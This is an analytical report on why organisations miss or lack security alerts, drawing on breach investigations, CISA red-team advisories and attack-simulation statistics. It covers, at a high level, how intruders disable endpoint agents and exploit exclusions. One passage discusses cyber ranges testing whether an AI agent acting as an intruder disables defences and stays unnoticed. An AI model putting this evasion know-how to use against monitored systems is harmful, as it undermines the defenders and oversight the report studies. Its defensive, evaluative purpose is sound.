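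On 15 July, the agency's EDR detected Stowaway on that server and raised an alert, but nobody at the agency saw it. Stowaway is a program that relays an intruder's traffic through one compromised machine to machines that can't be reached directly from the internet. The intruders spent the next 16 days scanning the network and guessing passwords. On 24 July they broke into a second GeoServer machine through the same flaw.

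The attackers also moved from the first server, where an alert from the agency's endpoint agent went unread, to a web server that had no endpoint protection. They used the web server as a relay into the internal network and moved from it to a database server.

The database server did have an agent. On 31 July its EDR flagged a file as suspected malware, and further alerts followed as the intruders tried other ways of copying the file across. The same product had detected the intruders earlier, but no one had looked at what it found. This time the security team isolated the server, began an investigation and asked CISA for help.

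CISA says that the agency missed an opportunity to detect the intrusion earlier. By 15 July the intruders had already been inside for four days. CISA does not say that reading the first alert would have prevented any particular harm, or report what, if anything, the intruders stole. It also does not say whether the EDR was in block mode when it detected Stowaway. If it was, blocking that one program did not end the intrusion.

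Prompt patching might have kept the intruders out, but the agency was less clearly at fault than CISA's main lesson suggests. CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that federal agencies must fix only on 15 July, four days after the first break-in. When the intruders took the second server on 24 July, the deadline had not passed, so the agency had broken no patching rule. Its main remaining protection was having someone read its security alerts.

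### Capita's 58 hours

Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, administers pensions for other organisations. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £14 million in October 2025 over a breach that exposed the data of about 6.7 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) traces the breach almost minute by minute.

At 7:52am on Wednesday 22 March 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, most likely from a compromised website. By 8:00 the EDR had detected it and raised a "P2" alert, the second-highest of Capita's four priority levels. The alert identified the machine and included the terms "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. At about 8:50 the security team received an automatic reminder that it was missing the target.

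At 12:21pm, the intruder logged in with an administrator account that controlled Capita's Windows network. On 23 March, the EDR also detected malware decrypting passwords stored in the computer's browsers. The security team isolated the computer at 6:07pm on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the first alert, but by then the intruder no longer needed that computer. The data theft began on 29 March and came to almost a terabyte. The ransomware followed early on 31 March.

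Capita argued that "58 hours without a response" was wrong, because the EDR had immediately stopped the malicious process. The ICO accepts in its public summary, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), that there was "some immediate automated action". It is more sceptical in the penalty notice, because Capita had not mentioned any such action when asked about it in 2024. In any case, the process had already run long enough to download QakBot, a program that steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike. If Capita is right, the EDR stopped one program, but the intruder still got through because the tool left the computer connected to the network.

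Capita also said that its team had been dealing with an unusually large number of alerts. P2 alerts had indeed doubled in March compared with the previous six months. But the ICO obtained the team's response figures, and they had been bad for months:

| Month | P2 alerts that met the one-hour target |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26% |
| December 2022 | 23% |
| January 2023 | 19% |
| February 2023 | 29% |
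| March 2023 | 25% |

The team did worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts, than in March. It often had only one analyst on a shift, while the ICO thought three would be typical for a company of that size. Managers knew about the problem and had asked in September 2022 for money to improve the team. Capita approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

These percentages are a rare measurement of something close to *r*, the chance that a person reads an alert and responds in time. The first section used an invented value of 0.2, and Capita's figures are not far above that. They probably understate *r* here, because the intruder took more than four hours to get the administrator account. An analyst who responded in three hours would have missed the target but might still have been in time.

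The ICO found that isolating the computer within an hour, or even within four, would more likely than not have contained the intruder and prevented the theft. It also identified a second cause, Capita's failure to properly separate its most powerful accounts from the rest of the network. This failure let the intruder get from an ordinary employee's computer to an administrator account in one morning. Capita's own testers had reported the weakness by August 2022.

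These are a regulator's findings, and Capita admitted the infringements. But it made that admission, and agreed not to appeal, in a settlement that reduced the fine. The ICO had first proposed £45 million. No tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning about what a faster response would have achieved.

### Medibank and Equifax

The Medibank case also concerns EDR alerts, but the account comes from allegations. In 2022, an intruder stole the personal information of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, sued the company in the Federal Court in June 2024.

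According to the regulator's court filing, the intruder used a contractor's stolen password to log in through Medibank's VPN, which did not require multi-factor authentication. Medibank's EDR raised alerts about the intruder on 24 and 25 August 2022 and sent them to a security team's email address. The regulator alleges that neither Medibank nor its outside security company properly triaged or escalated them. The intruder took about 520 gigabytes of data between 25 August and 13 October. Medibank's team escalated a different alert on 11 October, about seven weeks after the first ones.

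The court filing contains only the regulator's version, and Medibank said it would defend the case. The regulator argues that Medibank failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. It could win that argument without showing that a prompt response to the August alerts would have stopped the theft. If the regulator's dates are right, the theft began at about the same time as the alerts, so even a quick response might not have saved all the data, though it would have come seven weeks before the theft ended.

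At Equifax, an American credit bureau, security tools raised no alert because they could not inspect encrypted traffic. The device that decrypted it for them needed a valid digital certificate. The certificate had expired, so traffic passed through uninspected. On 13 May 2017, intruders entered through an unpatched website where consumers could dispute their credit records. They ran about 9,000 database queries over 76 days and took data on about 148 million people.

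On 29 July, Equifax staff installed a new certificate and noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately. The company took the website offline the next day. Investigators disagreed on how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic. A committee of the US House of Representatives put it at 19 months in its December 2018 report, while the US Government Accountability Office said the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach.

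The House committee concluded that a working certificate would have let Equifax see the traffic much earlier, and that this might have limited or prevented the breach. It is hard to doubt that Equifax would have seen the traffic earlier, since staff saw it on the day the device started working again. Whether that would have limited or prevented the breach depends on how much the intruders could have taken before someone reacted. The committee called the breach entirely preventable, but that judgment also took the missing patch into account.

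Unlike an agent in detect-only mode, Equifax's device left no record of the intruders. The network kept working normally, so nobody had an immediate reason to check the device.

### How much time the defenders had

The cases differ widely in how long the victims had between the first known alert and the main harm.

| Case | First known alert | Effective response | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, first workstation | 31 March 2021 | None before the encryption | 44 days after the alert |
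| HSE, servers | 7 May 2021 | None before the encryption | About a week after the alert |
| Federal agency | 15 July 2024 | After 16 days, prompted by later alerts | None reported |
| Capita | 22 March 2023 | Computer isolated after 58 hours, too late | Theft began 7 days after the alert |
| Medibank (alleged) | 24 August 2022 | After about 7 weeks, prompted by a different alert | Theft began within about a day |
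| Equifax | None | On the day inspection resumed | Theft during the 76 days before |

At the HSE and Capita, even a slow response could have come in time. An HSE analyst who opened the 31 March alert a month late would still have had two weeks to act. After isolating the first computer, Capita had nearly five days to look for the intruder elsewhere before the theft began. Its team had instructions to check how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did.

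The time available to respond depends on the intruder as well as the defender. At Capita, the decisive step took a little over four hours, whereas the HSE's intruder did almost nothing for five weeks. A team that answers its alerts after a day would easily have caught the HSE's intruder but not Capita's. So *r* falls when the intruder works faster, even if the analysts do the same work.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

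These reports are valuable for their detail. For the HSE review, PwC analysed more than 2,500 documents and other records and interviewed over 190 people. The ICO could demand records by law and check Capita's later statements against its earlier ones.

However, the evidence is incomplete and, in one place, inconsistent. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, so nobody could establish which alerts had reached the central console. PwC relied on the responders' forensic work without repeating it. Its report also lists one hospital among those where the ransomware ran, but says elsewhere that an outside company confirmed the hospital was unaffected.

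Hindsight is a bigger problem. An investigator begins with the outcome and works back to the alert that mattered, but the analyst on duty had to pick that alert out of the others without knowing what would follow. In the Capita case, the ICO argued that the alert deserved the highest priority because QakBot and Cobalt Strike often precede ransomware. Capita said it did not know the first file was a QakBot downloader when the EDR detected it.

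Judgements recorded before an attack are the best protection against hindsight bias, and both the HSE and Capita had several. The HSE had rated the likelihood of a serious cybersecurity problem at 75% in its risk register, and a presentation to its board in November 2020 listed many of the weaknesses that the intruder later exploited. Capita's own system graded the alert as high priority, and its target response time was one hour. So the investigators were mostly applying standards the organisations already had. PwC's finding that the HSE had serious gaps in 25 of 28 anti-ransomware controls is more open to hindsight bias, because PwC applied its own checklist after the attack.

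When a breach involves many gaps, it is also hard to tell how much each one contributed. Capita might have avoided the theft by responding to the alert or by separating its administrator accounts. The federal agency might have avoided its breach by patching faster. Capita could appear both in a count of breaches that responding to an alert would have prevented and in a count of those that better account controls would have prevented, so the two totals cannot be added together.

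Investigations on this scale also over-represent defective networks, even more than responders' case collections do, because they follow disastrous breaches. The US health department, HHS, described the HSE attack as the largest known attack on a health service's computer systems. Capita, Medibank and Equifax each lost the data of millions of people.

Investigations of single breaches are an especially poor guide to how often analysts miss alerts. Suppose every intrusion sets off ten alerts, and analysts have a 20% chance of acting on each one in time to stop the intrusion, independently of the others. They would miss all ten in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of intrusions, and stop the other 89%. An investigator who studied only the successful intrusions would find ten missed alerts in every one. These numbers are invented and real alerts are not independent, but studying only successful intrusions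 would also overstate how often alerts are missed by any other team that stops most of its intruders. Authorised attacks on live networks, such as CISA's red team exercises, avoid part of this problem because the testers choose the target before anyone knows how the attack will end.

The five cases therefore cannot show how common these failures are, but they do establish that each has happened at large organisations with money, legal duties and security products, sometimes for months or years. In the four cases where a tool raised an alert, according to the investigators or the regulator's allegations, the tool detected the intruder days or weeks before the victim understood what was happening. Better detection would have added little in those cases. The organisations lacked a setting that blocked the action, or a person with the time and knowledge to respond to it.

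## How often intruders switch security tools off

In the five breaches above, most of the security tools kept running, but people failed to act on what they detected. Intruders can also tamper with the tools so that there is nothing to act on. Sophos' press release *38% of “Fast” Ransomware Attacks in Report Occurred within 5 Days* (November 2023) reports that telemetry (the records that tools and operating systems collect) was missing in nearly 42% of the cases the company studied. Intruders had disabled or wiped it in 82% of those cases, or about 34% of all the cases studied.

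Intruders may not have been the only reason the records were missing. *The 2023 Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (Shier and Gunn, 2023), the study behind the press release, found that nearly a quarter of the organisations had no suitable logs. Some had not configured logging, some kept logs too briefly, and some had reinstalled the affected machines. If intruders destroyed telemetry in 34% of cases and a separate 24% lacked it for these other reasons, the total would be 58%, well above the 42% reported. At least 16% of cases must therefore have had both problems, assuming the figures describe the same cases. They may not, because the breakdown of causes covers only the first half of 2023, while the press release covers cases from January 2022 onwards.

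Later editions attribute more of the missing logs to the organisations themselves. In the 2025 edition, intruders had cleared logs in 17% of all cases, or about 36% of the cases with missing logs. For 2026, Sophos names general unavailability as the leading cause and does not give a share for deletion by intruders. The drop from 82% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 is weak evidence that intruders tamper less, because the 2023 figure also counted disabled protection and came only from IR cases. The 2025 edition included MDR customers, whose analysts may have expelled some intruders before any logs were cleared.

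### Tampering in Mandiant's 2025 investigations

Mandiant publishes more recent figures that separate disabled tools from deleted traces.

| What the intruder did | Share of 2025 investigations |
|---|---|
| Impaired defences in any way | 16.5% |
| Disabled or modified security tools | 10.2% |
| Disabled or modified a machine's firewall | 9.0% |
| Disabled Windows event logging | 4.4% |
| Removed traces in any way | 24.8% |
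| Deleted files | 15.5% |
| Cleared Windows event logs | 4.6% |

The 10.2% figure comes closest to measuring how often intruders switch off endpoint agents, although it also includes intruders who only changed a tool's settings. The 24.8% figure is a poor measure of tampering because it also counts removing traces, which an intruder can do by deleting their own malware without touching any security tool.

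The rate is probably higher among intrusions where the attacker had to get past a security agent. Many of Mandiant's cases involved hijacked cloud accounts, network appliances that cannot run an agent, or North Korean IT workers who had been hired as employees and used company laptops. If, for illustration, only half of the investigations involved an attacker who had to get past an agent, the rate among those would be about 20%.

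Some intruders plan their operations so that they never have to disable a security tool. Mandiant describes an espionage group, UNC5221, that broke in through a security appliance and then worked from backup and virtualisation systems, concentrating on devices without EDR and avoiding actions likely to raise an alarm. The tampering figures would not include such a group, even though it defeats endpoint security just as completely.

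### Ransomware crews

Ransomware crews have more reason to tamper with security tools, because encrypting thousands of files is hard to hide from a working endpoint agent. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that ESET, a Slovak security company, tracked nearly 90 programs in active use that are designed to disable these agents. Intruders across the groups first obtain high privileges, then disable the security software, and then start the encryption.

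"Standard equipment" does not mean that every crew uses one every time. About 13% of Mandiant's investigations were related to ransomware. Even if every recorded case of disabled or modified tools involved ransomware, those cases would make up only about 78% of the ransomware cases. The true share is lower if other intruders also disabled tools, or higher if Mandiant's investigators missed some cases.

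ESET's 90 is a count of programs, so it gives little indication of how many criminals or breaches were involved. ESET (2025) traced a tool for disabling security software that the RansomHub gang offered to its affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's ransomware, and found links to three rival gangs, Play, Medusa and BianLian. According to SecurityWeek, ESET had high confidence that a single affiliate working for all four gangs was behind the attacks. A tally of gangs would have counted that affiliate four times. Intruders also don't need the skill to write such a tool if a gang supplies one.

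The variety of these programs has grown, which SecurityWeek attributes to security products getting better at detecting the encryption software. ITWeb, also reporting on ESET's work, similarly argues that criminals would not bother with these programs if endpoint agents were no obstacle. But variety could also grow without any rise in tampering. Criminals need a new program once vendors learn to recognise the old one, so if vendors recognised each program sooner and criminals replaced it sooner, there would be more programs for the same number of attacks.

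Some evidence suggests that disabling security tools has become more common among intruders. In 2023, Shier and Gunn thought that most intruders turned to the more elaborate methods of disabling protection only as a fourth or fifth choice, after easier options had failed. Even then, disabling protection in some form was among the five most common miscellaneous techniques in their cases, in both fast and slow attacks.

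Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* highlighted tampering by ransomware crews in 2024, but the 2025 edition focused on antivirus exclusions (Microsoft, 2025). Intruders used exclusions to get past the antivirus in 30% of the human-operated ransomware incidents that Microsoft observed. An intruder who finds a broad exclusion may not need to switch the antivirus off, so tampering can become rarer without the defences improving.

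Mandiant recorded the use of excluded files or folders in 1.7% of its investigations. Even if all of those were ransomware cases, they would make up about 13% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, less than half of Microsoft's share. Microsoft makes the antivirus on many of these machines, so it may be more likely to notice exclusions. The two companies also see different victims, and neither publishes enough data to explain the difference.

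### Administrator rights and tamper protection

An endpoint agent normally runs with higher privileges than the person using the computer, so an intruder who gets in when an employee opens a malicious attachment usually needs to gain administrator rights before they can stop the agent. Administrator rights on one machine may be enough to attack the agent there, and an intruder with an account that controls the whole network can attack thousands of agents.

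This gives the defenders some time, though often not much. In the 2026 Sophos collection, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours from entry to their first attempt on the Active Directory servers that manage accounts. Those attempts may not all have succeeded, but Capita's intruder had a powerful administrator account after a little over four hours. By the time an analyst reads an alert from an agent in detect-only mode, the intruder may have stolen the passwords needed to switch the agent off.

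Tamper protection makes a security agent harder to disable. It blocks even local administrators from stopping the agent or changing its settings, and typically allows such changes only from the organisation's central console or with a separate code. An intruder can still get around it by taking over the console, or by exploiting a flaw that gives them deeper control of the operating system than an administrator has, but these extra steps take time and may raise an alert.

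### When an agent goes silent

A security agent normally contacts its central server at regular intervals, so the server can detect the silence when someone switches the agent off. Shier and Gunn advise defenders to investigate any telemetry signal that stops. This is good advice, but it is harder to follow for laptops than for servers. Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops, and 5% of them drop off the network each day because someone has closed the lid or gone on holiday. That makes 100 harmless silences a day, and an analyst would soon stop checking them. Servers run day and night, so one that keeps answering requests while its agent is silent deserves immediate attention.

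ITWeb quotes the view that finding a program designed to disable security agents usually means a more severe attack is coming, most likely ransomware.

Shier and Gunn compare two American organisations that intruders attacked with the Cuba ransomware in 2023. In each case, the intruder tried to disable the security software within the first hour. At the first organisation, a managed detection and response (MDR) customer, the antivirus stopped the attempts. An analyst had isolated two machines within about three hours, and the organisation was back to normal in two days.

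The second organisation had security tools on only some of its machines and no formal monitoring. Its tools raised alerts on the first day, including one about an attempt to disable protection, and nobody followed them up. Another attempt raised an alert over the next two weeks, and nobody followed that up either. The intruder eventually stole about 75 gigabytes of data and also encrypted files. The attack affected 215 devices, and full recovery took just over nine weeks.

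Sophos chose the two cases and sells the monitoring service that the first organisation used. That organisation had an agent that blocked the tampering and an analyst who responded, while the second lacked the analyst and much of the coverage. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of responding to the tampering alert from the effect of better coverage. It does show that tampering can trigger an alert, and that the second organisation had about two weeks to act on the warning.

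### Tampering destroys its own evidence

Responders can count only the tampering they find evidence of, and successful tampering can leave weaker evidence than failed tampering. A security agent that blocks an attempt to disable it can report the attempt to its server. If the attempt succeeds before the agent sends anything, the server may have only a gap in its records, which looks much like a failed update or a laptop that is switched off.

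The recorded rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the chance that responders recognise tampering when it has happened. Mandiant's 10.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 13% if its investigators recognised four cases in five, and about 20% if they recognised half. Nobody has measured how often responders recognise tampering. The chance is unlikely to be very low in ransomware cases, where investigators have a known victim and a strong reason to look, but it may be much lower in an espionage case discovered a year later.

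If a machine has already sent copies of its logs elsewhere, those copies remain after an intruder clears the originals. Windows also writes a new entry when someone clears its security log. But the central copies are at risk too. In the HSE attack, the ransomware encrypted the antivirus alert server. Shier and Gunn could not work out a dwell time for six of their 232 cases, and they note that such cases usually involve some failure of telemetry.

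We cannot tell from the published figures how often tampering succeeds. They leave out some successes because the evidence is gone, and some failures because defenders may never call a responder when an attack is blocked.

### Existing defects and the intruder's own actions

After a breach, the same symptom can have two quite different histories.

| What investigators find | A defect that existed beforehand | Something the intruder did |
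|---|---|---|
| No working agent on a machine | Nobody installed one, or it had stopped working | Disabled or removed it |
| No logs for the relevant days | The organisation never kept them, or overwrote them | Cleared them or switched logging off |
| The antivirus ignored a malicious file | An administrator had excluded that folder | Added the exclusion |
| A rule recorded an attack but let it through | An administrator had left it in detect-only mode | Changed it from block mode |

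When designers build a cyber range to test an AI agent as an intruder, they can decide beforehand whether the network has a missing security agent, a broad exclusion or a rule in detect-only mode. They can also turn tamper protection on or off. Tampering is an action the intruder takes during the test, so the test should measure, among other things, whether the AI agent thinks of it, obtains the rights for it and carries it out unnoticed.

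If designers switch off some endpoint agents in advance to imitate tampering, the AI agent skips a step that a real intruder would have to carry out, along with the time it takes and the alerts it may raise. Forbidding tampering causes the opposite error, because the AI agent cannot try to weaken the defences as a real intruder could.

Combining tools that intruders disabled with tools that were already not working can also count the same failure twice. Suppose investigators find that 20% of machines in breached networks had no working endpoint agent, and that intruders had disabled the agent on half of those machines. A range that copies these networks should start with 10% of its machines unprotected. If it starts with 20% and then lets the AI agent disable more, it will be weaker than the real networks.

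A range can also avoid losing evidence if its designers record events from outside the machines, for instance from the hypervisor and the network, where the AI agent cannot reach the records. They can then log each tampering attempt, whether it succeeded, whether it raised an alert, and how long the tool stopped reporting before anyone responded, which incident responders can rarely reconstruct in full.

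## What authorised attacks on live networks show

Incident responders see only the attacks that somebody discovered, and mostly the ones that did damage. Some of the missing cases come from red teams, groups of testers who attack a working network with permission, using the methods of real intruders. Because the testers know every step they took, they can also count the attempts that a tool blocked or an analyst caught.

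CISA runs these tests for US public bodies and critical infrastructure operators, and occasionally publishes the results without naming the organisation. Its advisories of March 2023, July 2024, November 2024 and August 2026 cover five organisations.

### Two organisations with similar alerts

For the August 2026 advisory, CISA tested an organisation that provides government services and a water and wastewater utility at the same time, using nearly identical methods. Starks (2026) notes in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that such tests are voluntary and that organisations request them.

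At the government organisation, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. The organisation's EDR raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but nobody acted on them. The testers knew this because they had broken into the security team's email. CISA found that thousands of false positives, some with higher severity ratings, had buried the real alerts.

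IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that the organisation had several security operations teams, which used different endpoint products and could not see each other's consoles. In one exchange, defenders investigating a server could not find out who owned it or what it did, so they closed the alert as a false positive. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that one of the two organisations learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards.

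At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Each time, the EDR let the malicious program run and connect to the testers, but it raised a medium-severity alert because a program had loaded an unexpected code library. Analysts isolated the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the testers' access.

This is one of the best available comparisons of how much difference it makes to read an alert, because the same testers attacked both organisations and the tools detected them at both. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by the water sector's information-sharing body, credits the utility's analysts with knowing what normal activity looked like and having the authority to act fast. That is plausible, but two organisations are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the utility having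 a quieter network with fewer false alarms.

The utility responded quickly, but the rest of its network was not secure. To continue the test, its IT staff ran the testers' program on a chosen machine. From there the testers found a service account's password in plain text, took over the whole Windows network and reached employees' cloud email. The analysts caught them again at a gateway to the network that controls the water equipment. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that CISA reported no previously unknown software flaws at either organisation. The testers relied on passwords, permissions and settings, and an endpoint agent has little to block when someone logs in with a valid password.

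### An organisation that relied too heavily on EDR

CISA's November 2024 advisory, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a test of about three months on a critical infrastructure organisation. The testers first sent phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but the organisation's EDR kept the testers out and raised an alert, which nobody read. A responder's case collection would probably never include this attempt, because it failed.

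The testers then found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server remotely. It was probably left over from an earlier security test. The organisation's security staff had already warned managers about the outdated software on that server, and the managers had accepted the risk. The staff later put a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, in front of the server, but they set it to monitoring mode, so it could detect attacks but not block them.

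The testers took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in. The EDR detected only a few of their programs. The testers avoided well-known malware and padded some files beyond the size the EDR would upload for analysis. A group of older machines had no EDR at all, and nobody discovered the testers there during the assessment.

CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection in the network itself. For example, it had no working system to check traffic between its internet-facing servers and its internal machines. This suggests that configuration was not the only problem. An EDR agent on every machine, with every rule in block mode, would have covered the older machines but still missed programs that no rule recognised.

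The defenders did better on their Linux servers. After CISA officially reported the web shell to them, they began searching for intruders, partly by analysing records of network traffic. Over several weeks they removed the testers from all but four machines. They also noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times. But the key was on a server that hundreds of systems depended on, and in a real attack they would have had to shut that server down.

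CISA also carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response, which it reports in 12 entries. They fall into three groups:

| Reported reaction | Actions by the testers |
|---|---|
| The organisation blocked the testers' connection or traced the affected machines | Mapping the Windows network; sending out 1 GB of data; connecting a workstation to an outside server; simulating ransomware |
| An automatic control dealt with the action, with no reported follow-up | Locking administrator accounts; creating a local administrator on a workstation, and on a server; putting well-known malware on a domain controller |
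| No reaction to the action itself | Scanning for open ports; creating network-wide administrator accounts; running commands on other machines from such an account; connecting a domain controller to an outside server |

The testers wanted the defenders to notice these actions, so four entries without a reaction is a poor result. The true result may be somewhat better, because CISA could not see everything the organisation did.

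The organisation missed one of the four actions only because its alert for new network-wide administrator accounts was switched off. After the organisation enabled the alert, the testers repeated the action and the alert appeared.

The outcome of the ransomware test depended more on employees than on tools. Two of the nine people who saw the fake ransomware reported it, and the defenders then found every affected machine. Five others probably just restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

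### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA's July 2024 advisory covers its 2023 assessment of a large federal civilian agency. CISA can test such agencies without advance notice, and it did not warn this agency's security operations team. The assessment lasted about eight months. For the first five, the testers imitated a state-backed intruder. They then told the security team what they had done and spent three months helping it improve.

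The testers got in through an unpatched server and, separately, through a phishing email. EDR products detected and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the program delivered by the email. However, the security team did not always read EDR alerts as part of its daily routine. The products also kept quarantined files for only 30 days, so some evidence was gone when investigators needed it.

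The testers used more than seven different remote-control programs, so losing one did not end their access. A fault caused one of these programs to send 8 GB of traffic across the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

Configuration errors also helped the testers. The agency used Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on Windows machines, but stored its rules where any user could read them. The testers looked up which folders the rules excluded and put their files there. Several firewalls elsewhere on the network were misconfigured or disabled by accident.

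After taking over the Windows network, the testers switched to methods that less skilled intruders use, hoping somebody would notice. At the end of the five months, the agency still did not appear to be investigating them. Its security team did not know that some of the agency's system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network.

During the joint phase, the security team made reading EDR alerts promptly part of its daily work, and the analysts began to identify new attempts to move between machines. This is a useful before-and-after comparison within one organisation, although by then the analysts knew that a red team was on their network.

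### How far five tests can take us

The organisation in the March 2023 advisory was large, with sites across the United States. CISA (2023) judged its cyber posture mature, but the organisation never detected the testers, even when they tried to trigger a response.

The testers took over the Windows network at all five organisations. Only the water utility detected them and cut off their first access without help. One in five is a very rough estimate of how many organisations could do this. If half could, a random sample of five would still include at most one of them about 19% of the time. The sample also isn't random, because most of the organisations asked to be tested and CISA chooses which results to publish. CISA does comment on its engagements in general in the advisory on the critical infrastructure organisation, where it says it is rare to find defenders who can secure and monitor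 Active Directory quickly and effectively.

The rules of a test can help either the defenders or the testers. At the critical infrastructure organisation, the defenders started searching only after CISA had reported the web shell, and a real intruder would not have reported it. But the testers and the trusted agents, the few employees who knew about the test, later agreed that the defenders should stop removing the testers and only report what they saw. The testers might have lost their remaining access if the defenders had carried on.

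Testers also avoid damage such as encrypting files or shutting down equipment, so they skip the noisiest part of a ransomware attack. CISA's testers are skilled and modify their tools to avoid detection. A less capable intruder would probably trigger more blocks and alerts.

### Automated simulations

Breach and attack simulation software runs harmless versions of attack techniques on a customer's network and checks what the security tools did. It can test far more techniques than a red team, though it tests them one at a time.

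Picus Security sells such a product and pools its customers' results in its yearly Blue Report. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the latest edition, which covers more than 338 million simulated attacks from January to June 2026.

| Average score for simulated attacks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 62% | 69% |
| Logged | 54% | 58% |
| Raised an alert | 14% | 14% |

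A tool may block an attack without raising an alert, so the 14% does not mean that defenders missed the other 86%. If these scores describe the same set of attacks, between 17% and 31% of them got through without an alert. The figure is 17% if every alert was for an attack that got through, and 31% if every alert was for an attack the tools blocked.

Logging was much more common than alerting. At most about 24% of the logged attacks raised an alert. For the rest, the organisation had evidence of the attack but no alert to draw an analyst's attention to it.

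Picus also found that performance problems caused 49% of detection rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier, while log collection problems caused 41%, down from 50%. These are shares of all failures, so the second figure can fall even if log collection doesn't improve. Neither category exactly matches the failures in the first section. For instance, a log may be missing because a machine has no agent or because the connection between two working systems is broken.

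Prevention rates varied widely between techniques. Once the simulated intruder had logged in, the tools prevented only 37% of its actions. They blocked about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by starting a service there, but only about 10% of attempts to explore the network and gather data. They blocked 1% of attempts at one form of tampering, stopping a machine from recording the commands typed on it.

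A well-configured network can still have a low prevention rate. Administrators explore their own networks every day with the same commands attackers use, so blocking those commands would disrupt their work. Defenders have to rely on alerts for such actions, which makes the 14% more worrying.

Capita's figures allow a rough estimate of how much alerts help. If 14% of the actions that get past the tools raise an alert, and analysts respond in time to a quarter of those alerts, about as often as Capita's team met its target, the tools would block 37% of all actions after a login and analysts would catch about 2%.

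Even a 2.2% chance of analysts catching the intruder at each action matters, because an analyst who isolates the machine may end the intrusion, whereas an intruder who is only blocked can try something else. Over 20 actions, the analysts have about a 36% chance of catching the intruder at least once, if the chances are independent.

CISA's data-theft test shows why simulations of single techniques can make defences look better than they are. A proxy, a server that passes on the organisation's web traffic, probably blocked the testers' first attempt to send out 1 GB. The testers then split the data into 100 MB pieces and succeeded. A simulation that made only the first attempt would have counted the theft as prevented.

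### Who runs the simulations

Picus has a commercial reason to publish gaps, since its product finds them. It also chooses which techniques to offer, and its customers choose which to run. A different mix of techniques could change the scores even if the defences stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* reported the 2025 fall in prevention, from 69% to 62%, as the first in two years. The rate has now returned to 69%, while the number of simulations has more than doubled. It is hard to tell how much of the fall or the recovery came from changes in the defences.

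Although the number of simulations is huge, the number of customers matters more for judging how typical the results are, because one customer can run the same test thousands of times on the same settings.

The customers are probably better defended than most organisations, because they care enough about their settings to pay for tests. SafeBreach (2026), another simulation vendor, describes its customers as organisations with "mature security stacks". Simulations can also miss coverage gaps if a company runs them only on machines it knows about. But Picus Security (2025) says its simulations run in live production environments, so they test the exclusions and detect-only rules that the customers use.

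### Too many alerts to read

The red team reports and the simulations do not show how many other alerts the analysts had to deal with. The four-year study by Yang and colleagues, described in the first section, measured this in working operations centres.

Reading 24,000 alerts a day, the low end of the range, at one minute each would take 400 hours, or 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The high end, 134,000 alerts, would take about 280 analysts. No ordinary company employs that many, so even a well-run team must leave most alerts unread and rely on software to decide which ones a person sees.

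When only 0.01% of alerts come from true attacks, even a good filter leaves mostly false alarms. At the low end of the range, a filter that kept 90% of the true alerts and discarded 99% of the false ones would leave about 240 alerts a day, of which about two would be true. At ten minutes per alert, five analysts could read them all in a shift, but they would close more than a hundred false alerts for every true one. Prinos and Brush cite a separate finding that analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false positives.

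At the government organisation in CISA's 2026 test, many false alarms had higher severity ratings than the real alerts. A team that sorted alerts by severity and ran out of time would have missed the intruders every day. The water utility's analysts opened medium-severity alerts within minutes, so their queue must have been short enough to allow it.

The noise can also grow quickly. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to companies' own use of AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026. About 94% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. That is a far higher share of real problems than Yang and colleagues found, but the two rates measure different things, because a "genuine risk" may be an employee using an unsafe tool rather than an attack.

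### Comparing the tests with real breaches

Evidence from real breaches and evidence from authorised attacks agree most closely on unread alerts. These contributed to the breaches at the Irish health service and Capita, and CISA's testers found them at three of the five organisations. The testers were not explaining a disaster, so hindsight is much less likely to have biased their results.

There is less evidence on coverage gaps. Sophos found unprotected machines in 29% of its breach cases, and CISA described older machines without EDR at one organisation. The tests are consistent with Sophos's figure but are too few to confirm it.

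The median intrusion in the latest Sophos collection lasted three days before detection, but CISA's testers spent five months in the federal agency's network. Most of the difference probably comes from the intruders' aims. Ransomware crews reveal themselves when they encrypt files, while CISA's testers were imitating spies, who try to stay hidden. Mandiant's median for espionage cases is 122 days, which is much closer to the testers' five months.

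The tests add little evidence about tampering with security tools, so Mandiant's figures remain the better source on it. CISA's testers mostly avoided the endpoint agents without switching them off, and at the federal agency they deliberately left the system logs intact.

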